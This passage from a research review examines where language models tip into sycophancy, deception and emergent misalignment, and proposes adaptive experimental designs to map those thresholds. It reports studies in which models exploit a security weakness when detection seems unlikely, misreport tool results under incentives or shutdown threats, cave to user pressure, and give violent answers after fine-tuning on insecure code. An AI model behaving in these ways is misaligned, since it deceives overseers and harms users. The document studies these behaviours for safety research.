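A learner that estimated s and h separately would choose the action with the higher probability, so its boundary would be the diagonal line s = h. Xu and colleagues assume a cruder learner that treats agreeing and correcting as opposites. If agreeing succeeds with probability θ, this learner takes it for granted that correcting succeeds with probability 1 − θ. After agreeing in a share π of past rounds, the value of θ that best fits its results is

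θ = πs + (1 − π)(1 − h)

The learner agrees if θ is above 0.5. Its estimate depends on its own past behavior, which leads to four regimes.

| s | h | θ after only agreeing | θ after only correcting | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Corrects |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Agrees |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Keeps doing what it did at first |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Alternates |

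In the third row, correcting works better. But a learner that starts by agreeing succeeds 60% of the time, concludes that correcting would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing, so it never finds out otherwise. In the fourth row, agreeing usually fails, so the learner concludes that correcting usually succeeds and switches to correcting. That usually fails too, so the learner switches back.

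The boundaries s = 0.5 and h = 0.5 divide the map into quarters. This learner reliably corrects users only in the quarter where h is above 0.5 and s is below 0.5. A learner with separate estimates would reliably correct them in half of the map.

### What the maps show

The results broadly match the predictions. Qwen2.5-72B mostly corrected users in the quarter where the theory predicts honesty and mostly agreed in the opposite quarter. In the honest quarter, the median rate of agreement was close to zero for all six models. The rate varied much more where both actions usually succeeded or both usually failed, and the flip rate was highest where both usually failed.

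A much simpler rule would produce a similar pattern of flips. Suppose a model repeats an action that earned a 1 and switches after a 0. If both actions succeed with probability p, it switches in a fraction 1 − p of rounds, which is 90% at p = 0.1 and 10% at p = 0.9. This rule involves no false belief about the user, and its flip rate changes smoothly, with no jump at p = 0.5. A high flip rate when both actions usually fail is therefore weak evidence for the theory. A model that picked actions at random would switch half the time, so only a flip rate well above 50% indicates regular alternation.

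The two explanations differ more when both actions are usually rewarded. The theory predicts that a run stays with its first action, while the simple rule predicts that the run eventually switches and that its first action stops affecting what it does. An experimenter could test this by comparing runs that begin with agreeing to runs that begin with correcting.

### The chance of getting caught

In the deception experiment, the model chooses between exploiting a security weakness and reporting it. Reporting always earns 10 points. Exploiting earns 100 points if security misses it and loses 100 if it is detected. If c is the probability of detection, exploiting earns an average of 100 − 200c points, which equals 10 at c = 0.45. Given c, a model that maximized its expected score would exploit the weakness when c is below 0.45 and report it when c is above 0.45.

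Xu and colleagues varied c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and gave the model one of three system prompts:

- The overconfident prompt put the risk of detection below 10% and told the model that it rarely changes this belief, "even after failures".
- The pessimistic prompt put the risk above 90% and made safety the highest priority.
- The conflicted prompt told the model to estimate the risk from its results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%.

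Models exploited nearly all the time with the overconfident prompt, even when detection was almost certain, and almost never with the pessimistic prompt, even when detection was impossible. With the conflicted prompt, the rate of exploiting fell as c rose, but often stayed above zero when c exceeded 0.45.

The first two results mainly show that the models followed their prompts, which told them what to believe and, in the overconfident case, not to learn from failure. "Deception" is also a loose term for the behavior in this experiment, since the model picks a risky action but does not have to say anything false.

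### Is safety a discrete phase?

Xu and colleagues conclude that "safety is a discrete phase determined by the agent's epistemic priors", meaning its initial beliefs, and does not vary continuously with reward size. The data are better evidence for different regimes than for sharp boundaries between them.

With the conflicted prompt, behavior changed gradually. Part of the reason may be the model's short memory, which can lead it to misjudge the risk of detection, so that even a sharp decision rule produces a gradual change. Suppose c is 0.3, so exploiting is the better choice, and the model has exploited ten times. There is a 15% chance that security detected at least five of those attempts, which would raise the model's estimate to 50% or more and lead it to report. It then gets no further information about the risk, so it may never return to exploiting. At c = 0.6, there is a 17% chance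 of four or fewer detections in ten attempts, which would make exploiting look worthwhile.

In the sycophancy experiment, neighboring settings are about 0.1 apart, which is too far to tell a jump from a steep but smooth curve. The plots that compare all six models also pool about 25 settings in each quarter, so they don't show where the change occurs or how steep it is.

The claim is about initial beliefs, but the experiment tested only three versions of them. A more direct test would state a single risk of detection in the prompt and vary it from 10% to 90%. The theory predicts that the model will switch from exploiting to reporting when the stated risk passes 45%. Intermediate rates, such as 0.3 and 0.6, over a wide range of stated risks would show that the change is gradual.

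### A proposal for an adaptive map

The following design is a proposal for the sycophancy experiment, and nobody has tested it.

| Part of the design | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Axes | s, h and the starting history (ten rounds of agreeing or ten of correcting) |
| First tests | 16 evenly spread settings, four in each quarter, with one run from each starting history |
| Label for each run | Unsettled if the model switches at five or more of the last ten opportunities; otherwise agreeing or correcting, whichever is more common in the last 11 rounds |
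| Surrogate | A Gaussian process classifier with three outcomes |
| Acquisition rule | The test expected to most reduce uncertainty about the likeliest outcome, summed over the whole map |
| Repetitions | One run from each starting history, then up to five where the result is doubtful |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the likeliest outcome is at least 95% certain everywhere except within 0.05 of a boundary, or after 500 runs |

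The rate of agreement alone can't distinguish all the regimes. A rate of 50% could mean that every run alternates, or that half the runs settled on agreeing and half on correcting. The label "unsettled" identifies the first case. To identify the second, the experimenter starts runs from two histories, one of agreeing and one of correcting. Each history consists of ten invented rounds in the prompt, with scores that follow the same probabilities s and h. If each run continues the action in its history, the setting probably lies where the theory predicts that the first action persists.

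The surrogate gives each outcome a hidden score and converts the three scores f₁, f₂ and f₃ to probabilities:

P(outcome k) = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + e^(f₃))

Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 79%, 11% and 11%. Each score has its own Gaussian process, so nearby settings have similar probabilities. The classifier that Betti and colleagues used separates only two regimes and assumes noise-free results, so it would need changes to work here.

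The acquisition rule has to distinguish uncertainty about the agreement rate from randomness in the model's behavior. Suppose 15 of 30 runs at one setting ended in agreement, compared with one of two at another. The best estimate of the chance of agreement on the next run is 50% at both settings, so a rule based only on unpredictability would rate them equally. But if all rates were equally plausible at the start, another run would provide 0.158 bits of information about the rate at the second setting and only 0.022 bits at the first. A rule based only on unpredictability could use all the available runs on settings where the model's behavior is random.

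The experimenter can choose tests in batches, as Dai and colleagues did. Betti and colleagues note that ordinary Gaussian process regression suits this because a test's effect on the uncertainty depends on its location, not its result. When a test has three possible outcomes, this is only approximately true, so batches should stay small.

Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that it helps to vary how many times each prompt is repeated. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* repeated prompts more often when their results were uncertain.

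The method in this 2025 paper needed 43–44% fewer answers than repeating every prompt equally often on tests of AI agents, and over 50% fewer on a conversation test. The reduction was small on a set of harmful requests where nearly all prompts produced the same refusal behavior.

### How much the proposal could save

If the boundaries are the two lines that the theory predicts, 36 of the 100 settings lie next to at least one of them (20 beside each line, including 4 beside both). An experimenter could run every setting twice, once from each starting history, and then run each of those 36 eight more times. That takes 200 + 288 = 488 runs, about half of the original 1,000, and doesn't require a surrogate.

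A surrogate can map a straight boundary without tests along every part of it. The two lines cross in the middle of the map and form four arms. Testing both sides of each arm in three places takes 24 settings, or 240 runs at ten per setting. The first tests add 32 runs, and checking the finished map at 14 settings chosen in advance would add another 28. The total is 300 runs, or 15,000 choices instead of 50,000.

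These figures are rough estimates, and winding boundaries or separate pockets would reduce the saving. A finer grid would increase it. On a 30-by-30 grid, for example, only 116 of the 900 settings would lie next to one of the lines.

A first step that needs no new runs would be to replay the search on the recorded ones, as Kusne and colleagues did with CAMEO. Each rule would be given the stored results only for the settings it chose, and would be compared with an evenly spread design that uses the same number of runs. The replay could not test the two starting histories because the original experiment did not include them.

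No published study appears to have mapped a deception boundary with adaptive design. The closest work covers other behaviors. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts with evenly split responses on refusal and sycophancy, and Huang and colleagues used a Gaussian process in ProEval to find prompts with high failure scores.

### Form and strength of social pressure

Social pressure is usually expressed in words, unlike rewards and detection risks, which are given as numbers. *Talked Out of the Truth* compared five ways for a user to push a wrong answer about an image: stating it, presenting it as a belief, expressing confidence in it, claiming authority, and saying that other people agree. The table shows how often five models adopted the wrong answer when the pressure came in the same message as the question, counting only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure.

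| Model | Statement | Belief | Confidence | Authority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 30% | 18% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 36% | 14% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 12% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 44% | 53% | 65% | 69% |
| Grok 4.2 | 53% | 29% | 25% | 39% | 39% |

Stronger pressure did not always have a larger effect. Mistral was the only one of the five models that a confident user swayed more than a user who merely stated a belief. For the other four, confidence had the smallest effect of any type of pressure.

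The ranking of these pressures also depended on timing. When the user objected in a second message, after the model had answered, the effect of confidence on Claude rose from 14% to 42%, while the effect of authority on Grok fell from 39% to 1%. Averaged over the models, authority had a stronger effect than consensus in a single message but a weaker one in a second message.

These differences could have come from the particular sentences chosen, so the researchers wrote three more versions of each form of pressure and repeated part of the single-message experiment. On the log-odds scale, effects varied 2.1 times as much between forms as between wordings of the same form, so wording mattered less than form but still too much to ignore when locating a tipping point. Statement remained the most effective form, followed by authority. Consensus was reliably more effective than belief, but the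 researchers could not reliably distinguish confidence from either.

Other studies also found that the effect depends on the kind of pressure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that each of three models was most vulnerable to a different kind, and that repeating the challenge was the least effective kind for all three. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presented the same personal situations and opinions to nine open-weight models in eight ways. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased sycophancy, while mentioning an opposing view or asking for an independent judgment tended to reduce it.

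The sensitivity score is the share of version pairs in which the model was sycophantic in one version but not the other, so the eight versions don't need to have an order. Eight versions form 28 pairs, so a model that is sycophantic in four versions scores 16/28 = 0.57, and one that is sycophantic in a single version scores 7/28 = 0.25. A high score isn't always bad, because a model can also score high by becoming less sycophantic when the user asks for independent judgment.

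Experimenters can still use strength as an axis within one form of pressure. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses four levels, one with no pressure and three with different levels of claimed authority. An experimenter would first have to check that the behavior rate rises from level to level, since Huang and Zhang found that the middle of three confidence levels had the largest effect on GPT-5 mini.

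### Incentives, pressure and opportunity to deceive

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) compared four conditions that might lead an AI agent to deceive. Pressure threatens a bad consequence, such as replacement after a missed deadline. An incentive offers a benefit, such as a higher ranking. Opportunity means nobody checks the agent's claims closely, and conflict means the agent can't meet all its goals honestly. In one example of deception, the agent claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reports that the file doesn't exist.

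The benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair contain the same facts and tools, but only one includes the condition. With a condition, the nine models deceived on average in 51% of tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, 37% of coding tasks and 87% of long projects. A low deception rate without a condition was weak evidence of a low rate with one. Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of long projects without a condition and in nearly all of those with one.

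In the tool-use tasks, incentives had the strongest effect on eight of the nine models. Pressure had the weakest effect on all seven non-DeepSeek models, and opportunity and conflict fell in between for most models. The two DeepSeek models deceived more than 70% of the time under every condition. The order of these effects applies only to the particular threats and benefits in the benchmark. A threat of replacement and a promise of a higher ranking have no common unit, so a larger threat or a smaller benefit might reverse the order.

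Xu, Yu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on 600 tasks, starting with an incentive and adding pressure, conflict and opportunity one at a time. Deception fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of the agent's responses contained safety warnings, which suggests that the combined conditions made the request look more like manipulation. The experiment tested only one model and added the conditions in only one order, so it can't separate the effect of having more conditions from the effect of each particular condition.

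As with sycophancy, the rate of deception without any inducement can already be close to the threshold. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models software tasks with requirements that could not all be met. Even in neutral versions, the models recognized the problem but presented the task as achievable in 49.9% of cases. With a 50% threshold, a search along an axis of increasing reward would start almost at the tipping point.

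### Designing for categories and reversals

A Gaussian process can share information between forms of pressure without placing them on one line. The experimenter gives each form its own strength axis and multiplies the usual correlation by a factor r, which describes how similarly two forms behave:

correlation = r × e^(−d²/2l²)

Here d is the difference in strength. Suppose r is 0.5 for authority and consensus. If a large test of authority finds a rate 20 percentage points above the surrogate's prediction, the prediction for consensus at the same level rises by 10 points. If r is 0, results for one form don't change the predictions for the other. The software can estimate r from the data, but a few tests per form won't give a reliable estimate. The levels also need a separate check, because the second level of authority may not be as strong as the second level of consensus.

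Repeated trials should vary the wording of the prompt. Forty answers to one wording give an accurate rate for that wording only. Splitting them into ten answers to each of four wordings also shows how much the rate depends on wording. If the four rates fall on both sides of the threshold, the experimenter can report a range for the tipping point instead of a single value.

Simple halving can't be relied on to find tipping points when the deception rate rises and then falls. Claude Opus 5 deceived in only about 9% of neutral tool-use tasks, which had none of the conditions. Its rate rises above 50% as conditions are added, then drops back below 50% by the time there are four. A search that tested only zero and four conditions would miss both crossings. A surrogate that doesn't assume a rising curve can represent both, but only if some of the first tests use one to three conditions. If the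 surrogate models honest completion, deception and refusal as separate outcomes, it can also show that the second crossing reflects more refusals.

With only a few categories, a complete grid is better than an adaptive search. Four conditions that are either present or absent give 16 combinations, so collecting 40 answers for each would take 640 in total. This would show whether the number of conditions matters or whether a particular one triggers refusals. Adaptive design becomes useful once each condition has several strengths, because five levels per condition, including absence, give 625 combinations.

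Labeling an answer as deceptive also requires checking that the model knows the correct one. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first asked each model a neutral question about what a company owed a customer. It then gave the model a business reason to deny the claim, and scored only cases in which the model had answered the neutral question correctly. Without such a check, some errors caused by ignorance could be labeled as deception, creating false boundaries where the questions become harder.

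Some categorical conditions can be replaced with a numerical scale. In one set of games from *Lying to Win* (2026), the model never deceived when there was no threat or when it only stood to lose. Under a threat of shutdown, it deceived in 17% to 83% of games, depending on the kind of object in the game. The games included no condition between losing and shutdown, so these results can't show whether the change is abrupt. An experimenter could tell the model how likely it is to be shut down if it loses, and vary that probability from 0 to 100%. An adaptive search could then test probabilities as close together as necessary.

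## Fine-tuning: when training makes a model broadly misaligned

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and it can change behavior that the examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence to make quick cash. This effect, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly elsewhere, is called emergent misalignment.

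The number of training steps is an axis like any other. Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, is a setting on that axis, and the behavior rate is the share of its answers that are misaligned. Developers want to know where this rate crosses a threshold because an earlier checkpoint may have learned the task without becoming broadly misaligned.

### How common the effect is

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. Training on any data can erode a model's good behavior, so they trained a second copy of each model on secure code and measured the gap between the two. Each copy completed 240 sentences three times each, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 fully aligned. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code copy of DeepSeek-V3.1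 wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described confronting the person with a gun and pulling the trigger.

They trained nearly all the open models with two random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The table covers the five models with a statistically significant gap for at least one seed.

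| Model | Seed | Gap after training | Last step without a significant gap (of 40) | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 0.99 (not significant) | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | 1.34 (not significant) | – | – |
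| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 100 | 0.34 (not significant) | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100% |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap on both seeds, which gives the headline figure of 2 in 12. That figure is sensitive to the significance test, which counted a gap only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B's gap of 0.99 just missed this cutoff, at 5.1%, while Qwen3-235B's almost identical gap of 1.02 passed easily. The two gaps for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base differ by about as much as the uncertainty in either one, so the model may not have behaved differently in the two runs.

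The training data matters at least as much as the model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of unrelated prompts after medical or sports training and 35% after financial training. Schreiber and Goldstein saw larger gaps in larger models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size across eight open models and 13 datasets.

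### Stopping before the side effect

Schreiber and Goldstein found the last safe checkpoint by working backward from the end of training until they reached one with no significant gap. At that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. They conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early avoids it.

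This method tends to date the onset late because it treats any gap that isn't statistically significant as no gap. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the reported probabilities imply that a gap had to reach nearly two points to count, so its "safe" checkpoint at step 36 could have been a point or more worse than the control. Working backward would also miss earlier misalignment that had faded. The evidence is strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had learned nearly the whole task by step 8 and ended with gaps of three to four points.

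Early stopping did not work for medical advice. The last safe checkpoints came at steps 1 to 4, when training loss (the error that training reduces) had completed an average of only 39% of its eventual drop. No model completed 90% of the drop before the gap appeared. One reason is that the test sentences are about safety and harm, topics that reckless medical advice already involves.

Stopping training early may also hide misalignment instead of preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was closer to its fully trained copy. Across three such prompts, it gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully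 trained copy and 21–27% for the secure-code copy.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model, so Schreiber and Goldstein could not use early stopping on GPT-4o. Instead, they cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to 3% of the default. The gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one lower rate, so the result doesn't show where between 3% and 100% of the default the misalignment sets in.

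Changing the learning rate may not help with other data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate during training. No schedule gave clearly better behavior at the same or lower training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment increased gradually as the loss fell. This pattern is closer to the medical results than to the late onset seen with insecure code.

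### The search for an internal transition

A sudden change inside the model could show a developer which checkpoints to test. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls such changes an established phenomenon and cites several studies from 2025. In one, models learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. In another, the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push on the model's weights, peaked well before behavior changed. Such a peak could serve as an early warning.

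In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and repeated the experiment in the order safe, risky, safe. Training adjusted only an adapter, a small set of added weights. To detect a sudden turn, they compared the direction the adapter's weights had moved over the previous five steps with their direction over the next five. Every 25 steps, they also collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

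Training on risky advice did make the model misaligned. The weights changed direction sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but the timing did not match the change in the misalignment rate, and the later phases had no similar turn. A delay alone would not contradict the earlier studies, since one of them found that behavior changes after the internal signal. The lack of a similar turn in the later phases is stronger evidence against using the signal as a warning.

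Rao and colleagues also found that 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and make the model resist further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could make the model misaligned again. The difference in length therefore explains much of the apparent quick and lasting recovery, but not why the model became misaligned in the first place.

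The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein compared many models with controls, so their design can show how often misalignment occurs and whether it follows the learning of the task. But about eight checkpoints per run are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep rise. Rao and colleagues followed one model closely and report no repeated seeds, so their design can show that an internal signal is unreliable, but not how often it would fail in other models. Their finding about length calls for caution in any comparison of two training sets, including secure and insecure code.

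### How the cutoff changes the rate

Many studies of emergent misalignment have a judge score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and count scores below 30 as misaligned. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested how much this cutoff matters. They studied an effect different from emergent misalignment, in which a model carries a behavior from a context where it is appropriate into one where it is harmful. For example, a model that has learned to recommend keeping all research data may recommend keeping all audio recordings from people's homes.

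Their scale runs the other way, with 100 the most misaligned, and they normally count scores of 70 or more as misaligned. The judge gave the advice about home recordings a 78, so it counts with a cutoff of 70 but not with one of 80. When they moved the cutoff from 50 to 90, the measured rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three topics.

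The position of a tipping point is less robust than that pattern. Suppose a model's median misalignment score starts at 10 and rises by one point per training step. Half the answers count as misaligned at step 40 with a cutoff of 50, at step 60 with a cutoff of 70, and at step 80 with a cutoff of 90. Training makes the model worse under all three cutoffs, but the tipping point shifts by up to 40 steps.

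The measured misalignment rate can also depend on whether a score exactly at the cutoff counts as misaligned. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored answers from a model fine-tuned on legal data, using the alignment scale with its cutoff of 30. The misalignment rate was 26.9% if a score of exactly 30 did not count and 42.0% if it did. When they used a weighted average of the judge's possible scores instead of its most likely score, the rate was 32.7% under both rules. On another set of answers, switching the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%.

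Harmless training data can also produce a nonzero rate of misaligned answers. After Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art, music and similar subjects, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A search with a 5% threshold would report a tipping point in that run, so the search needs a control model trained on harmless data.

A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviors changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and scored each change from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible rate). They also gave each model the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate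 of zero on the eight questions, averaged over the models, but raised discrimination by 0.18.

### Two kinds of sycophancy, two stages of training

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. A base model first learns to continue text, then learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and from comparisons between answers (preference optimization). Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy in 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They used multiple-choice questions and read each option's probability directly from the model.

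In one test, Yao and colleagues put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. Base models already deferred to such claims, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The researchers made ten comparisons of this kind between speakers or wordings. The difference went in the same direction for base models and the released models trained from them in 196 of 200 cases.

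In the other test, the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered. Base models mostly kept their answers, while the later checkpoints gave up correct answers more often. The researchers excluded one base model, OLMo-2, because it stopped answering with a letter. Sycophancy toward a claim in the prompt thus comes from the first stage of training, while giving in to an objection comes mainly from the later stages.

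The later training stages vary in their effects. The Tülu-3 models gave in to objections most often after supervised fine-tuning, and less often after preference optimization. OLMo-2 gave in more often with every stage after the base model.

A model can also switch its answer less often because it has become more certain. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the user's wrong answer 10%. The log-odds between them are ln 8 ≈ 2.1, so a claim that shifts them by 2.5 toward the wrong answer changes the model's answer. If later training makes the probabilities 98% and 0.5%, the log-odds are 5.3, and the same claim no longer changes the answer. The model looks less sycophantic even though the claim shifts its log-odds just as much. In Yao and colleagues' data, later training increased the lead of the model's preferred answer by a factor of about 2 to 20. A search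 across checkpoints should therefore record the shift in log-odds as well as the changed answers.

### Searching the checkpoints of one run

A training run passes through every step anyway, so saving 64 checkpoints takes little more compute than saving one. The experimenter can then test the checkpoints in any order. Testing a new data mix, learning rate or seed, however, requires a new run.

If the rate crosses the threshold once and stays above it, repeatedly halving the search range finds the first of 64 checkpoints past the tipping point in six evaluations. If the run might never tip, the search can take a seventh. At six evaluations each, five seeds take 30, compared with 320 for testing every checkpoint. With 720 completions per evaluation, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, the totals are 21,600 and 230,400 completions. Testing controls trained on good data at the same steps doubles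 both totals.

Halving reduces the compute needed for testing but not for training. If a training run takes as much compute as 50 evaluations, five runs take as much as 250. Halving cuts the number of evaluations by more than 90%, from 320 to 30, but it cuts total compute only by about half, from the equivalent of 570 evaluations to 280.

None of these studies searched checkpoints adaptively. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints at fixed intervals, as did Rao and colleagues. Yao and colleagues tested the ones that developers had released.

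### Reversals, seeds and training order

A rise and fall in misalignment like Tülu-3's would mislead a binary search. Suppose a model is misaligned from checkpoint 10 to checkpoint 30, recovers, and becomes misaligned again at checkpoint 50. The search tests checkpoint 32 first and, because the model behaves well there, discards all earlier checkpoints. After five more tests it reports checkpoint 50 as the tipping point. A developer might then choose checkpoint 25 because it seems early enough to be safe, even though the model is misaligned there.

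Testing every eighth checkpoint first would reveal both spells. The rate would cross the threshold in three of the intervals between tests, and three halving steps in each interval would locate the crossing. This would take 8 evaluations for the first pass and 9 for the halving steps, or 17 in total. A spell of fewer than eight checkpoints could still fall between two tests and be missed.

A tipping point found with one seed may not hold for another. Qwen3-235B's last safe step was 24 with one seed and 12 with the other. Some runs may never tip. If 40% of runs with a recipe become misaligned, there is a 36% chance that two seeds will both stay aligned and an 8% chance that five all will.

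Collecting more answers from the same training run can't correct for variation between seeds. Suppose the misalignment rate after training averages 20% but varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 720 answers from one run, the standard error of the estimated average is about 10 points, nearly all of it from the choice of seed. Spreading the same 720 answers over five runs reduces it to about 5 points. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset because using more would have required substantially more computation. Their error ranges therefore leave out variation between runs.

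Two models trained on the same examples can behave differently if they saw them in a different order. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, a model that has just finished the risky phase may differ from one that saw the same risky advice before the safe advice. The definition of a setting therefore needs to include the training order as well as the amount of risky data.

For a similar reason, a checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a model trained for half as long. Many schedules lower the learning rate toward the end, so the midpoint checkpoint hasn't had the small final adjustments that a complete short run would include. A developer who plans to train for 20 steps should test a 20-step run, even if step 20 of a longer run looked safe.

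### A two-level search

A two-level search could address these problems by choosing training runs at one level and checkpoints at the other. Nobody has tested the design proposed below.

1. Train a few recipes, each a combination of data mix, order and learning rate, with three seeds each. Train a matching control on good data for every run.
2. Test every eighth checkpoint of each run.
3. Use halving inside every interval where the rate crosses the threshold, and repeat doubtful tests.
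4. Fit a surrogate model to all the runs together. It estimates an average curve for each recipe and how far individual seeds depart from it.
5. Choose the next run. If seeds of one recipe disagree, add another seed. If they agree but two similar recipes tip at very different steps, train a recipe between them. The choice also has to weigh the expected information against the price of a run.

With five seeds of one recipe and one crossing per run, the checkpoint tests would take 5 × (8 + 3) = 55 evaluations, before controls and repeats. That is 25 more than halving alone, but still far below 320. The surrogate could reduce the number of evaluations for later seeds by predicting where they will tip. A few tests should stay evenly spread, in case a new seed behaves differently.

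An experimenter could also run the coarse tests during training. If the aim is only to find the first crossing, training can stop soon after the rate passes the threshold. This saves computation that halving on a finished run can't, but the experimenter would miss any later recovery.

A measure that takes less compute might help choose which checkpoints to test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compared the probabilities that models gave to a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned answer to the same question. Fine-tuning shifted the balance toward the misaligned answer in nine of ten validation pairs for each of three models. Because no answers have to be generated or judged, an experimenter could calculate this measure at all 64 checkpoints and run the full test where the measure changes fastest. The experimenter would first have to check that it rises with the rate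 of misaligned answers during training, since the study compared models only before and after fine-tuning.

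## Model size: deciding which training runs to pay for

Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, but testing each new model size requires training a model from scratch. The computation is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. If D grows in proportion to N, a model ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters takes as much computation as 64 runs with 134 million or 1,024 runs with 34 million.

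An experimenter can avoid the cost of training by testing models that others have already trained. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) used benchmark scores for 63 existing base models from 16 families and reported that the relation between reasoning and truthfulness reverses at about 3.5 billion parameters.

### What changes at 3.5 billion parameters

The reasoning scores come from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The truthfulness scores come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Across the eight Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters, those that do better on HellaSwag tend to do worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.989. Among large models from the Llama, Falcon and OPT families, the correlation is above +0.78.

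To find where the relation reverses, Amin compares each model with the next larger one in its family and divides the change in the TruthfulQA score by the change in the HellaSwag score. If HellaSwag rises by 10 points and TruthfulQA falls by 2, this ratio, γ, is −0.2. Amin then fits

γ = γ₀ log₁₀(N/N_c)

where γ₀ is a slope and N_c is the critical size, at which γ is zero.

As long as HellaSwag scores keep rising with size, γ is zero where TruthfulQA scores stop falling and start to rise. The critical size is therefore at the bottom of a U-shaped curve, and a search for it would be Bayesian optimization for a minimum, not level-set estimation. The curve is nearly flat there, so small errors in the scores can move the estimate a long way. The fitted formula is a straight line in log N that passes through zero without a jump, which doesn't match Amin's description of the transition as sharp.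 "Lying" is also too strong a word for a base model picking a popular misconception from a list.

The figure of 3.5 billion applies only to Pythia. Its 95% interval, from 2.9 to 13.4 billion, comes from a bootstrap, which repeats the fit on 1,000 random redraws of the data. The top of the interval is above the largest Pythia model, so the whole family could be below its critical size. The two ends differ by a factor of 4.6 in size, or about 21 in training cost if the amount of training data grows in proportion to size. Only two of the eight models are larger than 3.5 billion. The correlation of −0.989 also suggests that any reversal is small, because a straight falling line accounts for 98% of the variation in the TruthfulQA scores.

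Other families have very different critical sizes:

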